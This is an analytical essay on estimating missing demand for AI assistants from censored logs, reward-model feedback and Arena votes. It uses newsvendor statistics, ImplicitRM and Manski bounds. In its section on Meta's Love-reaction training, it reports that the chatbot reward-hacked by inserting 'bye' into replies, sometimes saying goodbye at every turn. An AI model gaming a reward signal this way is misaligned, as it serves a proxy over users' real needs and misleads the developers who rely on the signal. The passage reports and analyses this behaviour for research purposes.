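The same records can be good enough for one decision but not for another. If an unsold loaf cost the baker as much as a lost customer, ρ would be 0.5, and she could find the best level from the records she has. In the earlier example of message caps, the highest cap was 20 messages, and 450 of the 500 users with that cap stayed below it, so F is 0.9. Suppose the provider has to reserve computing capacity separately for each user. If it considers a blocked message nine times as costly as an unused one, ρ is 0.9 and it can learn how much to reserve, but at 19 times as costly it can't, because ρ is then 0.95, which is above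 F. Average demand is even harder to recover, because it depends on how far above 20 the other 50 users would have gone.

### Hedging when the records stop too low

A seller doesn't know F, but she can estimate it without bias from the days when she had her largest stock, because sales on those days fall below b exactly when demand does. Hssaine and Sinclair build their algorithm, Robust Censored Newsvendor, on this fact:

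1. Take the days with stock b and calculate the share that ended with something left over.
2. If that share is clearly above ρ, order the amount that would have covered a fraction ρ of those days.
3. If it is clearly below ρ, order b + w × (M − b).
4. If it is too close to tell, order b.

The margin that counts as "clearly" depends on the number of days. With the setting from the paper's tests, 500 days at the boundary give a margin of 4.4 percentage points. When ρ is 0.9, the seller needs at least 95 such days, even if she had stock left on every one, before the algorithm can show that her records reach high enough.

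They tested the algorithm on simulated demand spread evenly between 0 and 100, with ρ at 0.9 and a best stock level of 89. The seller had 500 days of records at each of two stock levels. When the higher level was about 70, the algorithm's worst-case regret was 4.5% above the minimum possible. Kaplan–Meier's was 200% above it, because that method has no estimate of demand above the higher stock level and so orders about 70. When the higher level was about 95, above the best level, both methods came within 0.2% of the lowest possible cost, but a seller who treated sales as demand still paid 11% more than necessary.

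Hssaine and Sinclair also used sales records from the Chinese grocer Dingdong. They had to infer stock levels from the hours when each product was out of stock, so their results are approximate. If a lost sale costs three times as much as an unsold unit, past stock had been high enough for 83% of product and store combinations. The share fell to 66% when a lost sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit, and to 49% when it costs 49 times as much.

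Where past stock had been too low and lost sales were most expensive, Kaplan–Meier's average regret (cost above the minimum) was at least 26 units, compared with 1.9 for the robust algorithm. Where past stock had been high enough, Kaplan–Meier did better, with an average regret of at most 1.3, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 for the robust algorithm. The robust algorithm uses only the days with the highest stock, which averaged fewer than four per combination. Hedging is therefore worthwhile mainly for a seller with good reason to think her stock was always too low.

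### Tasks that no released model could do

An assistant's closest equivalent to an observable boundary is the set of tasks its best released version can do. Applying the newsvendor result to assistants is a proposal, and it fits some kinds of demand better than others.

Message caps fit well because they are quantities and the provider knows the highest cap it has ever set. Kinds of task fit less well. Suppose no released assistant can submit a benefits form to the government agency for an applicant. Some users may ask anyway, and the log will contain their failed requests. But most people will never ask for something they assume is impossible, so the number of failed requests could be tiny even if nearly every applicant would like the help.

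The baker knows that 71 loaves come after 70 and can set a maximum of 100, but a developer has no such scale for tasks and may not think of the task people want most. The robust algorithm can therefore help a developer decide how far to raise a cap, but not which new ability to build. To help with that choice, developers can survey people and ask them to imagine a system that could do the whole task, as the WORKBank survey of US workers did.

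### Did image generation reveal old demand or create it?

Releasing a new feature moves the boundary, much as a larger delivery does for a shop. ChatGPT's new image-generation features in April 2025 are a large example. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version. According to a summary of the study, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025), these features spurred growth in multimedia, which includes creating and analysing images, from 2% to over 7% of usage. *How Are We Really Using AI?*, an online article about the same study, gives the same figures.

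Declines in other uses explain very little of multimedia's rise from 2% to 7% of usage. Technical help, such as programming, fell from 12% to 5% over the same year. If those seven out of every 100 messages had disappeared and nothing else had changed, multimedia's share would have risen only to about 2.2%. People were clearly sending many more messages about images. If total messages also doubled during the year, the number of multimedia messages would have grown sevenfold.

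It is less clear whether people had wanted these images all along. Some surely had, since multimedia already made up 2% of usage before the new features arrived. Others may have switched from another image generator, so their demand was already being served but did not appear in ChatGPT's earlier log.

The release also seems to have created demand. Use peaked in April, when pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli spread across social media. Few people can have wanted a Ghibli portrait of their family before seeing other people's, so a survey in 2024 would not have found this demand.

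The users had changed too. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Some of the growth in multimedia may therefore come from new users who would have wanted images no matter when they joined. Images can also take several attempts, so one person who wants a birthday card may send six messages.

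A burst of use followed by a decline would not settle the question either, because a backlog of unmet demand and a passing fashion would both produce that pattern. The rise shows that usage before the release was a poor guide to what people would ask for afterwards, but not how much of the extra five percentage points came from demand that already existed.

A staggered release could separate some of these explanations. Suppose a developer adds form-filling for a random 5,000 users in January and for another 5,000 in March. In February, the first group asks for 400 forms, while the second group makes 60 requests that fail. Both groups have seen the same news and the same posts from friends, so the difference of 340 comes from having the feature. The failed requests amounted to 15% of what people asked for when they had the feature.

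The developer could use that ratio to estimate demand for features that don't exist yet. If another kind of request fails 30 times a month in a group of this size, the developer might guess that about 200 people would make it if it worked. This assumes that people are equally willing to try both kinds of impossible request, which they may not be. Having the feature may also have given some of the first group the idea of using it, so the 400 may include demand that the feature created. The developer could reduce this problem by asking both groups, before the release, whether they had a form to fill in and what they planned to do about it.

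### Which extra data to collect first

A population survey that includes non-users should come first, because it is the only one of the likely sources that reaches people who never open an assistant. It can also supply the market share needed to determine the scale. The survey should ask what people needed help with recently and where they got it, because people asked whether they would like an AI assistant are likely to guess.

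The main difficulty is that the survey needs a large sample. Pew's survey of chatbot use had about 5,000 respondents, which is plenty for national figures. But if 4% of them had filled in a benefits form in the past month, the developer would have only 200 answers about that task. A market share of 25% estimated from 200 people has a margin of error of about six percentage points. In our example, that would put the number of people who left between about 500 and 960. The survey would also have to recruit people who are rarely online, which makes each answer more expensive.

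The privacy burden is moderate. Respondents agree to take part and don't have to hand over any conversations, but questions about benefits, debt or illness are sensitive. Linking the answers to people's accounts would reveal more, and the developer can estimate a market share without it.

The next source is logs of refusals, failures and caps, which are probably the easiest data to collect because the provider already runs the systems that refuse requests and enforce the caps. For each request, the log should record which model and features were available and whether the assistant refused, failed or stopped at a limit. These records cannot determine the scale or show demand from people who never ask, but every other source is harder to interpret without them.

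Much of this information requires no text. For example, when a user reached a cap reveals little about that person. The wording of failed requests is far more sensitive, because people may have been asking about a crime, an illness or sex. Automated analysis can reduce the need for staff to read it. *How Are We Really Using AI?* describes Clio, an Anthropic system that finds patterns across millions of conversations without any person seeing individual messages. Anthropic also used Clio to find that its safety filters had flagged too many descriptions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Deleting every flagged conversation would have removed the evidence of that mistake.

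Staggered feature releases rank third. They add little burden if the developer was going to release the feature anyway, although some users have to wait and engineers must keep two versions running. The order of release has to be random, as with the message caps. Staggered releases intrude little on privacy because the developer can compare group totals without following individuals.

Releasing a feature to random users doesn't reach people without accounts. A developer could get some information about them by releasing the feature in some regions before others and comparing how many people sign up. Because regions differ in many ways, a convincing comparison would need several regions in each group.

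The most expensive way to get extra data is to deliberately offer more than seems necessary. Hssaine and Sinclair point out that a seller who places repeated orders can influence what she observes later, unlike one who works only from old records. Huh and colleagues (2011) used this in their method, which updates a Kaplan–Meier estimate after each order. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013) studied how censored demand affects such repeated decisions.

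To learn more about demand, the baker would need to bake 100 loaves a day for a while. If demand never exceeds 70, this wastes 30 loaves a day, so a 30-day trial wastes at most 900. Her worst-case regret from hedging at 90 loaves was 20 a day, so the trial could make up for that waste after 45 days. But she would gain nothing if 90 turned out to be the right number.

An assistant provider could lift the message cap for a random sample of users. For tasks that no model can do, it could have human experts complete the work for a small group of volunteers, which would show what people ask for when help is available. The main cost of lifting a cap is computing, which may be modest for a small sample. Paying experts costs much more, and it intrudes on privacy more than any of the other options, because strangers would read the applicant's form and perhaps her medical history. The provider would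 need her explicit consent, and people who consent may want different things from those who don't. The provider also couldn't offer dangerous help to find out how many people want it.

Either trial would have to last long enough for people to change their habits. A user who has been limited to ten messages a day for a year may not notice for weeks that the cap has gone. A user who knows the cap will return on Friday may rush through all the requests they had been saving up, which would lead the provider to overestimate their demand in an ordinary week.

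## How could a reward model be corrected for missing demand?

A reward model trained on logged feedback can have three faults. Its scores may rank replies correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Its training data may include reactions from only a few users, most of whom feel strongly. Some requests that people want help with may also be rare in the data or missing. Each fault needs its own correction. For example, counting each comparison about benefits forms 50 times to make up for a shortage of them would not show whether the replies were useful.

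### Scores without a fixed zero

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A over B) = e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>B</sub></sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two replies. Adding the same number c to both scores multiplies every term in the first fraction by e<sup>c</sup>, which cancels out. Scores of 1 and 0 therefore give A a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of −2 and −3. In the terms of *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant, much as sales alone could not show how many people left the shop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant is arbitrary for each prompt. If a poem scores 5 and an answer about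 a benefits form scores 2, a developer can't conclude that the poem served its reader better.

Now suppose users can also reject both replies, and rejection has a score of 0. The logit model then predicts these choices among 1,000 users:

| | Scores of 1 and 0 | Scores of −2 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 576 | 114 |
| Choose B | 212 | 42 |
| Reject both | 212 | 844 |

In both columns, 73% of the users who accept a reply choose A. A comparison that forces everyone to pick one doesn't show that 21% of users in the first column and 84% in the second would rather have neither.

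This matters when a developer is deciding whether to show a reply at all, or looking for the kinds of request that the assistant handles badly, but not when they only want to rank replies to the same prompt.

### Keeping the "neither" answers

Allowing a "neither" answer restores the level, because a reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of people who chose it to people who rejected every reply. The scores from the table are log(576/212) = 1 and log(114/844) = −2, so the two cases no longer look alike.

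Some developers have already collected such answers and then removed them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, annotators could say that neither reply was valid if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Nvidia left these answers out of the training data. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has over 40,000 comparisons and excludes every comparison for which even one of the three to five annotators gave that answer. Arena, a website where visitors compare models, has a similar "both bad" button.

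Removing the answers makes sense for learning which of two replies is better, but it also removes the prompts on which the models did worst. If annotators rejected replies as often as the users in the table did, a panel of three would include at least one rejection 51% of the time in the first case and 99.6% of the time in the second. The real filter probably removed fewer prompts, since "not valid" is a harsher judgment than "I'd rather have neither".

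The data also has to keep its natural proportion of rejections. Rho and Lee, who built the reward model with an outside option, warn against rebalancing the data when rejections are very common or very rare. For instance, discarding half of the rejections at random would raise every score by log 2 (about 0.69), making some unacceptable replies appear acceptable.

Near-identical replies cause an error in the other direction. Suppose half of all raters would reject a certain reply, so its score should be 0. If the assistant produces two almost identical versions, half of the raters will still reject both. But the logit model treats the versions as separate chances to please, so it predicts that only a third of raters will reject two replies with scores of 0. Fitting the model to the actual rejection rate of half therefore lowers both scores to −0.69. Developers could reduce this error by showing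 raters replies that differ, or by sometimes showing one reply alone.

Rho and Lee assume that people expect more from an answer to a factual question than from a piece of creative writing, so even an accurate score of 0 means only "just good enough for this request". The score also reflects the rater's standard, which may differ from the user's. A paid rater loses nothing by rejecting two poor checklists, but an applicant with a deadline tomorrow might gladly take one of them.

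The evidence for the method is limited. Rho and Lee tested it on a small language model that continued film reviews, with a program that detects positive sentiment in place of human raters. Their tests show that a known zero isn't enough on its own. The system accepted a bad reply on 104 of 1,000 prompts when it generated only one reply, and on 210 when it picked the highest-scoring of 32. Picking the top score from a large batch favours replies that the reward model happens to overrate. The researchers' cautious setting, which required a score well above zero, reduced the number to 63.

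Developers could also have raters compare replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within one prompt, and argues that comparing across prompts can make annotations more reliable because the differences in quality are usually larger. Such comparisons would put replies to different prompts on a common scale, so a developer could see that replies about forms are worse than replies about poems, but not whether either kind is good enough. It is also unclear how a rater should judge whether a passable answer about a disability benefit is better than a good poem.

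### What Meta learned from Love reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* is a large test of training on ordinary users' reactions. Only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, so most replies that pleased users were presumably labeled the same as those that didn't.

Meta had some grounds for choosing Love reactions as its signal. Among new users, a 10-point higher rate of Love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The reward model also predicted reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users.

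But the reactions clustered in a few kinds of conversation: bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to end a chat warmly. Someone who got help with a benefits form might be just as pleased but never think to leave a heart.

The team trained three versions of the chatbot, giving predicted Love reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. It assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version with a weight of 0, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more Love reactions and the 0.3 version received 28% more, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 37% for the latter. The 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra Love reactions per 100,000 messages.

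Along with this rise, scores from a separate reward model for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the one with the highest weight. The chatbot had also learned a shortcut to higher reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the share of the chatbot's replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, it said goodbye at every turn while the user was still typing.

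The reward model also penalised valid refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when the assistant says no. Meta tried filtering such examples out with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so it relied on the separate safety reward instead. This kind of patch works when developers know which good replies go unrewarded. They have no separate reward for a correct but dull explanation of question 12 on a benefits form. (Whether a refused request should count as unmet demand at all is a different question.)

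The experiment is strong evidence that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction. The paper treats Love reactions as a proxy and does not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

### Separating satisfaction from the habit of reacting

Wang, Yang and colleagues designed a method called ImplicitRM to avoid treating silence as dislike. It starts from their formula in which a recorded reaction, such as copying a reply, requires both that the user liked the reply and that she was inclined to act. Every reply then belongs to one of four groups, and only one of the groups leaves a trace in the log. Suppose the model currently estimates a 50% chance that the user liked a certain reply and a 40% chance that she was inclined to act:

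| Group | Reaction in the log? | Share of all such replies | Share of those without a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it, inclined to act | Yes | 20% | none |
| Disliked it, inclined to act | No | 20% | 25% |
| Liked it, not inclined to act | No | 30% | 37.5% |
| Disliked it, not inclined to act | No | 30% | 37.5% |

A reply of this kind that gets no reaction therefore counts as 37.5% liked and 62.5% disliked, whereas a simpler method would count it as entirely disliked.

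ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks on top of a language model. One estimates s, the chance that the user liked the reply, and the other estimates t, the chance that she was inclined to act. Training repeats two steps. The first works out w, the probability that the user liked each reply given what the log shows. This is 1 if she reacted, and otherwise

w = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

The second step adjusts the satisfaction network to reduce the average of

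−[w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

over all replies, which pulls each s towards its w. The other network gets the same treatment with the probability that the user was inclined to act. This is the same pattern of filling in and refitting as the EM method that airlines use for sold-out flights.

The researchers tested the method against 15 others on three datasets. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method's scores explained.

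| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating no reaction as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Weighting by the inverse chance of a reaction | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but its lead over the best alternative was small, and other methods had lower average absolute error on the first two. On one safety benchmark, an assistant trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.88, compared with 0.77 for one whose reward model had treated silence as dislike.

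However, the researchers created the missing feedback in these tests by hiding some of the ratings. All three datasets originally had a rating for every reply. In the simulation, the chance that a user acted on a reply depended on whether the user liked it, not on the task. The tests therefore didn't cover the problem that motivated the method, which is that people copy facts but not small talk.

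### Two explanations for the same silence

The paper proves that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective one would calculate knowing everyone's opinion. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, which one can't verify from the log.

Suppose users react to 9% of the replies about benefits forms. They might like 90% of the replies and react to 10% of those, or like 30% and react to 30% of those. Both cases would produce the same log, since 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3 both equal 0.09.

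Training doesn't settle which explanation is right. With the first, w for a reply without a reaction is 0.81/0.91, or 89%. Averaging over all replies gives 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.9, the satisfaction rate the model started with. With the second, w is 23% and the average is again the starting rate, 0.3. Training leaves either rate unchanged, however many replies the log contains. Since the two networks have the same inputs and structure, they could also swap their estimates without changing the predicted reactions.

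The split therefore depends on modelling assumptions. One plausible assumption is that users' inclination to act depends only on the kind of task. Under that assumption, if one style of answer about forms gets reactions 9% of the time and another gets them 3% of the time, users like the first style three times as often as the second. But the satisfaction rates could be 90% and 30%, or 30% and 10%. The developer learns which style is better but still doesn't know the level of satisfaction, so can't tell whether either style is good.

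Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons add information but leave the same kind of gap, which Morandi and Viswanathan describe as two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 conversations about forms produce 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Half of the users may have been satisfied, with 4% of the satisfied and 8% of the dissatisfied pressing a button. Or 80% may have been satisfied, with 2.5% of the satisfied and 20% of the dissatisfied pressing one. Outside knowledge can help decide between these explanations. Morandi and Viswanathan cite surveys of online products in which negative feedback was 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive feedback. The first explanation requires a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 8, so the first is more believable.

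In their simulations, true satisfaction was 62%, and without such knowledge the plain average of the ratings was 36 points too low. Weighting each topic by the inverse of its response rate still left the estimate 25 points too low, because within each topic unhappy users were more likely to respond. One of their models predicted the observed feedback almost as well as the best one but missed the true figure by 26 points, so a good fit to the feedback doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The team also dropped 49% of the interactions because their topics were too sparse to form a group. This is a serious drawback for finding missing demand, which is likely to be in sparse topics.

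Developers could measure satisfaction directly by asking a random sample of users whether a reply helped. If 90% of those asked about forms say yes and 9% of replies get a reaction, the inclination to act must be about 10%. The sample can be small, but most of the people in it have to answer, or the survey will have the same bias as the buttons.

Asking a second language model for the missing opinions is cheaper, but such judges often miss real improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a judge pairs of revised replies, one that fixed a real user's complaint and one that didn't. The judge preferred the fixed reply in only 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. It was hard to tell which replies had fixed a real complaint, and human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic labels. When the researchers planted the errors themselves,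 agreement was much better, and the judge chose correctly in 55% of cases with the large model's revisions and 81% with the small one's.

### Giving rare requests more weight

None of these corrections adds requests that users never typed. Training reduces a reward model's average error over the logged prompts, so each kind of task influences the model in proportion to how often it appears in the log.

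Suppose people want help with 500 emails and 500 benefits forms, but the log contains 490 requests about emails and only 10 about forms. Forms then have 2% of the influence on training, although they are half of what people want. The standard correction weights each request by the inverse of its chance of being logged. That chance is 0.98 for emails and 0.02 for forms, so each email request counts as 1.02 and each form request as 50. The weighted totals are then 500 each, which matches what people want.

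The weights make the data representative on average but also much noisier. If a rater picks the wrong reply in one of the ten comparisons about forms, that mistake counts as much as 49 comparisons about emails. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that formula, the 500 logged requests contain about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

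The chance of being logged is also hard to know. A shop website that selects which products to show can record the probability of each selection. A provider doesn't choose who asks about forms, so it has to estimate the chance from a survey or another outside source. If the survey estimate of demand for forms is 1,000 instead of 500, each logged example about forms will count as 100 instead of 50.

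Developers often limit extreme weights. With a maximum of 10, the ten forms would count as 100 requests against 500 emails. Training would be steadier, but the reward model would be fitted to a population in which only a sixth of requests concern forms. *DOLCE* (2025) criticizes trimming in general because it changes the population that the estimate describes, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn about the part with little or no data.

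### When the chance of being logged is zero

If nobody asks about forms at all, weighting can't help, because there is no row in the data to multiply. The same problem arises when people ask but the assistant never gives a certain type of reply. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyse this second case. They consider a system that chose actions in the past, and ask how well a new system would have done. The usual estimate is the average over the log of

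(chance that the new system takes the action / chance that the old system took it) × reward

The estimate is correct on average if the old system at least sometimes took each action that the new one might take. Otherwise, it leaves out whatever the untried actions would have earned, and more data of the same kind can't correct it.

Suppose rewards run from −1 for useless to 0 for perfect, and the old assistant answers every request about a form with a checklist, which earns −0.25 on average. A new assistant gives the same checklist 40% of the time and otherwise fills in the form so badly that it earns −1. Its true average is −0.7. The log contains only checklists, so the estimate omits the filled-in forms and comes to 0.4 × −0.25, or −0.1, which makes the new assistant appear close to perfect. If rewards ran from 0 to 1, filled-in forms would count as worthless even if they were excellent.

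Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies. Developers can forbid actions that the old system never took, fill in guessed rewards for them, or allow only new systems that rarely take them. The last worked particularly well in their experiments, but a developer who wants to serve missing demand can't rely on it, because a new system that stays close to what the old one did will have the same gaps. Guessing rewards lets the assistant try something new, but the result depends on how accurate the guesses are. For tasks that nobody asks about, the developer has to collect new prompts, from surveys or from people with real forms to fill in, and have people judge the replies.

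### Comparisons that remain valid

Missing requests do not always distort a reward model's rankings. Each comparison is between two replies to the same prompt, so the better reply to a question about a form is the same whether the log contains ten such questions or 10,000. The ranking stays correct if three conditions hold.

Correcting a reward model for missing demand requires enough labeled examples of the missing kind of prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model's scores far from its labeled data are extrapolations. A model trained only on emails may still rank replies about forms correctly, but its training data has no examples to check this against.

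The reward model must also be flexible enough to learn different preferences for different tasks. Suppose raters prefer short replies to requests about emails and detailed replies to requests about forms. A model that can learn only one rule about length will favour short replies everywhere, because most of the data is about emails. Weighting the data would change how that model compromises between the two preferences. A model that can learn both rules doesn't have to compromise, so weighting would make little difference to its rankings.

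Finally, the people who ask must want the same kind of reply as the people who don't. Imagine that 80% of the applicants who use a chatbot prefer a long explanation to a short one. Only 30% of those who stay away prefer the long one, because many of them find long English texts difficult. If three times as many applicants stay away as use the chatbot, just 42.5% of all applicants prefer the long explanation, so the log would favour the wrong reply. Giving the logged applicants more weight wouldn't fix this, because 80% of them would still prefer the long explanation.

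Even if a reward model's rankings are perfect, the prompts used in the final step of training may come from a log with the same gaps. Developers can change those prompts more easily than they can repair the feedback, and some already do. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia chose general and scientific prompts from WildChat by topic and complexity. But it could choose only from what users had typed, and the mix of languages in the multilingual part followed ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. As a result, Korean has a slightly larger share than Spanish, which far more people speak.

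### Does training make the gaps wider?

These faults could reinforce one another. An assistant improves most at the tasks with the most feedback, people bring it more of those tasks, and the next log contains even more of them. This would resemble the spiral-down effect in airline ticket sales.

Meta measured one part of this loop. Among the ten most common uses of its chatbot, training on feedback increased Love reactions most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where they had already been most frequent in the training data. The helpfulness score fell, which suggests that other qualities can get worse at the same time.

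The next part, that people stop asking for what an assistant does badly, is an inference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers a possible example. Annotators saw smaller differences between replies to multilingual prompts than between replies to most others. The researchers suggest that ShareGPT's users, who wrote their prompts before April 2023, may have kept to simple requests because models were then weak in languages other than English. Another explanation they give is that a different company supplied the annotators for those prompts.

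In its experiment, Meta compared versions of the chatbot over a single round. It did not follow users to see whether their requests changed, or train another version on the new reactions, so it is unknown whether the gaps grow from one round to the next.

Gaps in performance between tasks need not grow. Suppose equal numbers of people want companionship and help with forms, the assistant fails at 20% of the first task and 60% of the second, and people ask only for help that would succeed. Companionship then makes up two thirds of the log. If training cuts each task's failure rate by a fraction equal to half that task's share of the log, the rates fall to about 13% for companionship and 50% for forms, compared with 15% and 45% if the log had equal numbers of prompts for each. The uneven log slows progress on forms, but the gap still narrows from 40 points to 37 because forms had more room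 for improvement. A self-reinforcing decline would require the assistant to get worse at forms, or to improve so slowly that people gave up on it.

A provider could test whether the spiral is real by training one version on prompts in their logged proportions and another on prompts weighted by a survey of demand. It would then give each version to a random group of users and run the loop for several rounds. If the spiral is real, requests about forms should become rarer in the first group than in the second.

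## How would missing demand change a helpfulness score?

Developers also use logs to judge whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one, usually by comparing average success over the logged requests. This average can fall when an assistant improves, because a better assistant attracts people with harder requests.

### Two scores

Suppose N people want help with something. L of them ask an assistant, so they appear in its log, and H of those get the help they wanted. Of the people who don't ask, U would have got help if they had. Then

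Logged score = H / L

Demand-weighted score = (H + U) / N

The log contains L and some evidence about H, but N and U must come from other sources. H / N, the share of people the assistant helped, is also useful.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have easy tasks and half have hard ones. Everyone with an easy task asks the assistant, and it helps 90% of them. Only 40% of the people with hard tasks ask, and it helps 30% of those who ask. A new model then raises the success rate on hard tasks to 50%. People hear about the improvement, and 90% of those with hard tasks now ask.

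| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks in the log | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| People helped with easy tasks | 450 | 450 |
| Hard tasks in the log | 200 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| People helped with hard tasks | 60 | 225 |
| Logged score | 510/700 = 72.9% | 675/950 = 71.1% |
| Share of all people helped | 51% | 67.5% |

The new model helps 165 more people, but its logged score is lower. If the original 200 people had been the only ones to bring hard tasks, the new model would have helped 40 more of them and the score would have risen to 78.6%. The 250 newcomers lower the score because their success rate, 50%, is below the average for the log.

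The logged score can also rise when an assistant gets worse. If success on hard tasks fell to 20% and only 50 of the people with hard tasks still asked, the logged score would rise to 83.6%, while the share of people helped would fall to 46%.

Running both models on the same requests avoids this problem. If the newcomers' tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, the old model would have helped 585 people (61.6%) on the 950 requests in the new log. That comparison correctly ranks the new model higher, but it doesn't show how many people still go without help.

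### What the log can show without assumptions

Under the old model, 300 people never asked. The demand-weighted score is between 51% (510/1,000), if the assistant would have failed all of them, and 81% (810/1,000), if it would have helped them all. Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the people are missing from the log, so measuring the logged requests more carefully can't narrow it. With the new model, only 50 people are missing, and the range is 67.5% to 72.5%.

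The new model helped more people, but the two ranges overlap, so without assumptions a developer can't rule out that the old model would have done better if everyone had asked. To do better, the old model would have had to succeed with more than 55% of the people who stayed away, but it succeeded with 30% of the people who brought it hard tasks.

These bounds also depend on knowing how many people are missing. If a survey found that 600 people had stayed away instead of 300, the range for the old model would be 39% to 85%. If nobody has estimated the number, the score could be almost anything.

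Assumptions about the people who stayed away narrow the range quickly:

| Assumption about the 300 people who didn't ask the old model | Demand-weighted score |
|---|---|
| None | 51% to 81% |
| They would do no better than the people who asked about hard tasks | 51% to 60% |
| They would do exactly as well as those people | 60% |
| They would do as well as the average person in the log | 72.9% |

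A developer who quotes the logged score as the assistant's helpfulness to everyone relies on the assumption in the last row. That assumption is a bad one in this example because all the missing people have hard tasks.

Inverse weighting would produce the 60% figure by counting each logged hard request 2.5 times. That figure will be too high if people with the hardest tasks are the least likely to ask. If the old model would have helped only 10% of the absent people, the true score is 54%.

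The range of 51% to 60% rests on a weaker assumption, and it makes sense if people stay away because they expect the assistant to fail. But some people stay away for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as not knowing how to use a chatbot. If the assistant would have helped 60% of the absent people, the true score is 69%, well above the range. A developer who trusted it would badly underestimate what better outreach could achieve with the existing model.

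Data can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the developer randomly selects 50 of the 300 people, asks them to try their tasks with the old model, and sees 10 succeed. The estimated score is then 57%, give or take about three points. The developer still has to assume that people behave in the trial as they would at home. Someone may persist longer with a confusing reply when a researcher is beside her.

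### Votes that both replies are bad

Both scores need a standard for success, which most comparisons between replies lack. Arena's "both bad" button is a partial exception.

In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) calculated the share of votes that were "both bad", meaning the visitor rejected both replies. He used only battles between the top 25 models, so that pairs of weak models wouldn't dominate the result. The share was roughly 17% to 20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released its o1 model, and to about 9% in the latest period he showed.

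Progress was uneven across subjects. The rate for mathematics fell a long way from around 25% to 27%, while creative writing improved less. Gostev also looked at about 40,000 prompts that called for expertise. For expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Medicine, finance and law improved less. He suggested, as a possible explanation, that developers may have concentrated less on those fields in training.

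The 9% is the share of battles in which both replies were voted bad, so the failure rate of a single model could be much higher. If nine of 100 battles got a "both bad" vote, each of the other 91 could still contain one bad reply or none. That means between 18 and 109 of the 200 replies were bad, or 9% to 55%.

Even this calculation assumes that people press the button whenever both replies are bad, which they can do only if they notice. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used two language models to check the replies in Arena votes on mathematical problems with a definite answer. When one reply was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Someone who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one has no reason to reject it. The applicant with the benefits form would have the same difficulty, because she is asking about rules she doesn't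 know.

Voters also pick a winner when the responses differ little. The data contained more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles.

### How harder prompts can hide progress

Gostev warned that people's prompts and expectations have changed since Arena's early days, so the "both bad" rate doesn't measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose that at first 30% of prompts are hard, and that visitors reject both replies for 30% of hard prompts and 5% of easy ones. The overall rate is 12.5%. Two years later, the rejection rates have fallen to 20% and 3%, but 55% of prompts are hard. The overall rate is 12.35%, almost the same, although models have become much better at both kinds of task.

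There is some evidence of such a shift. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a substantial rise in hard prompts and coding in data from spring and summer 2025, with hard prompts reaching 37% of the total. But LMArena had changed the language model that labels the prompts. In its tests, the new labeller found 60% of the hard prompts and the old one found 49%, so part of the rise probably came from better labelling.

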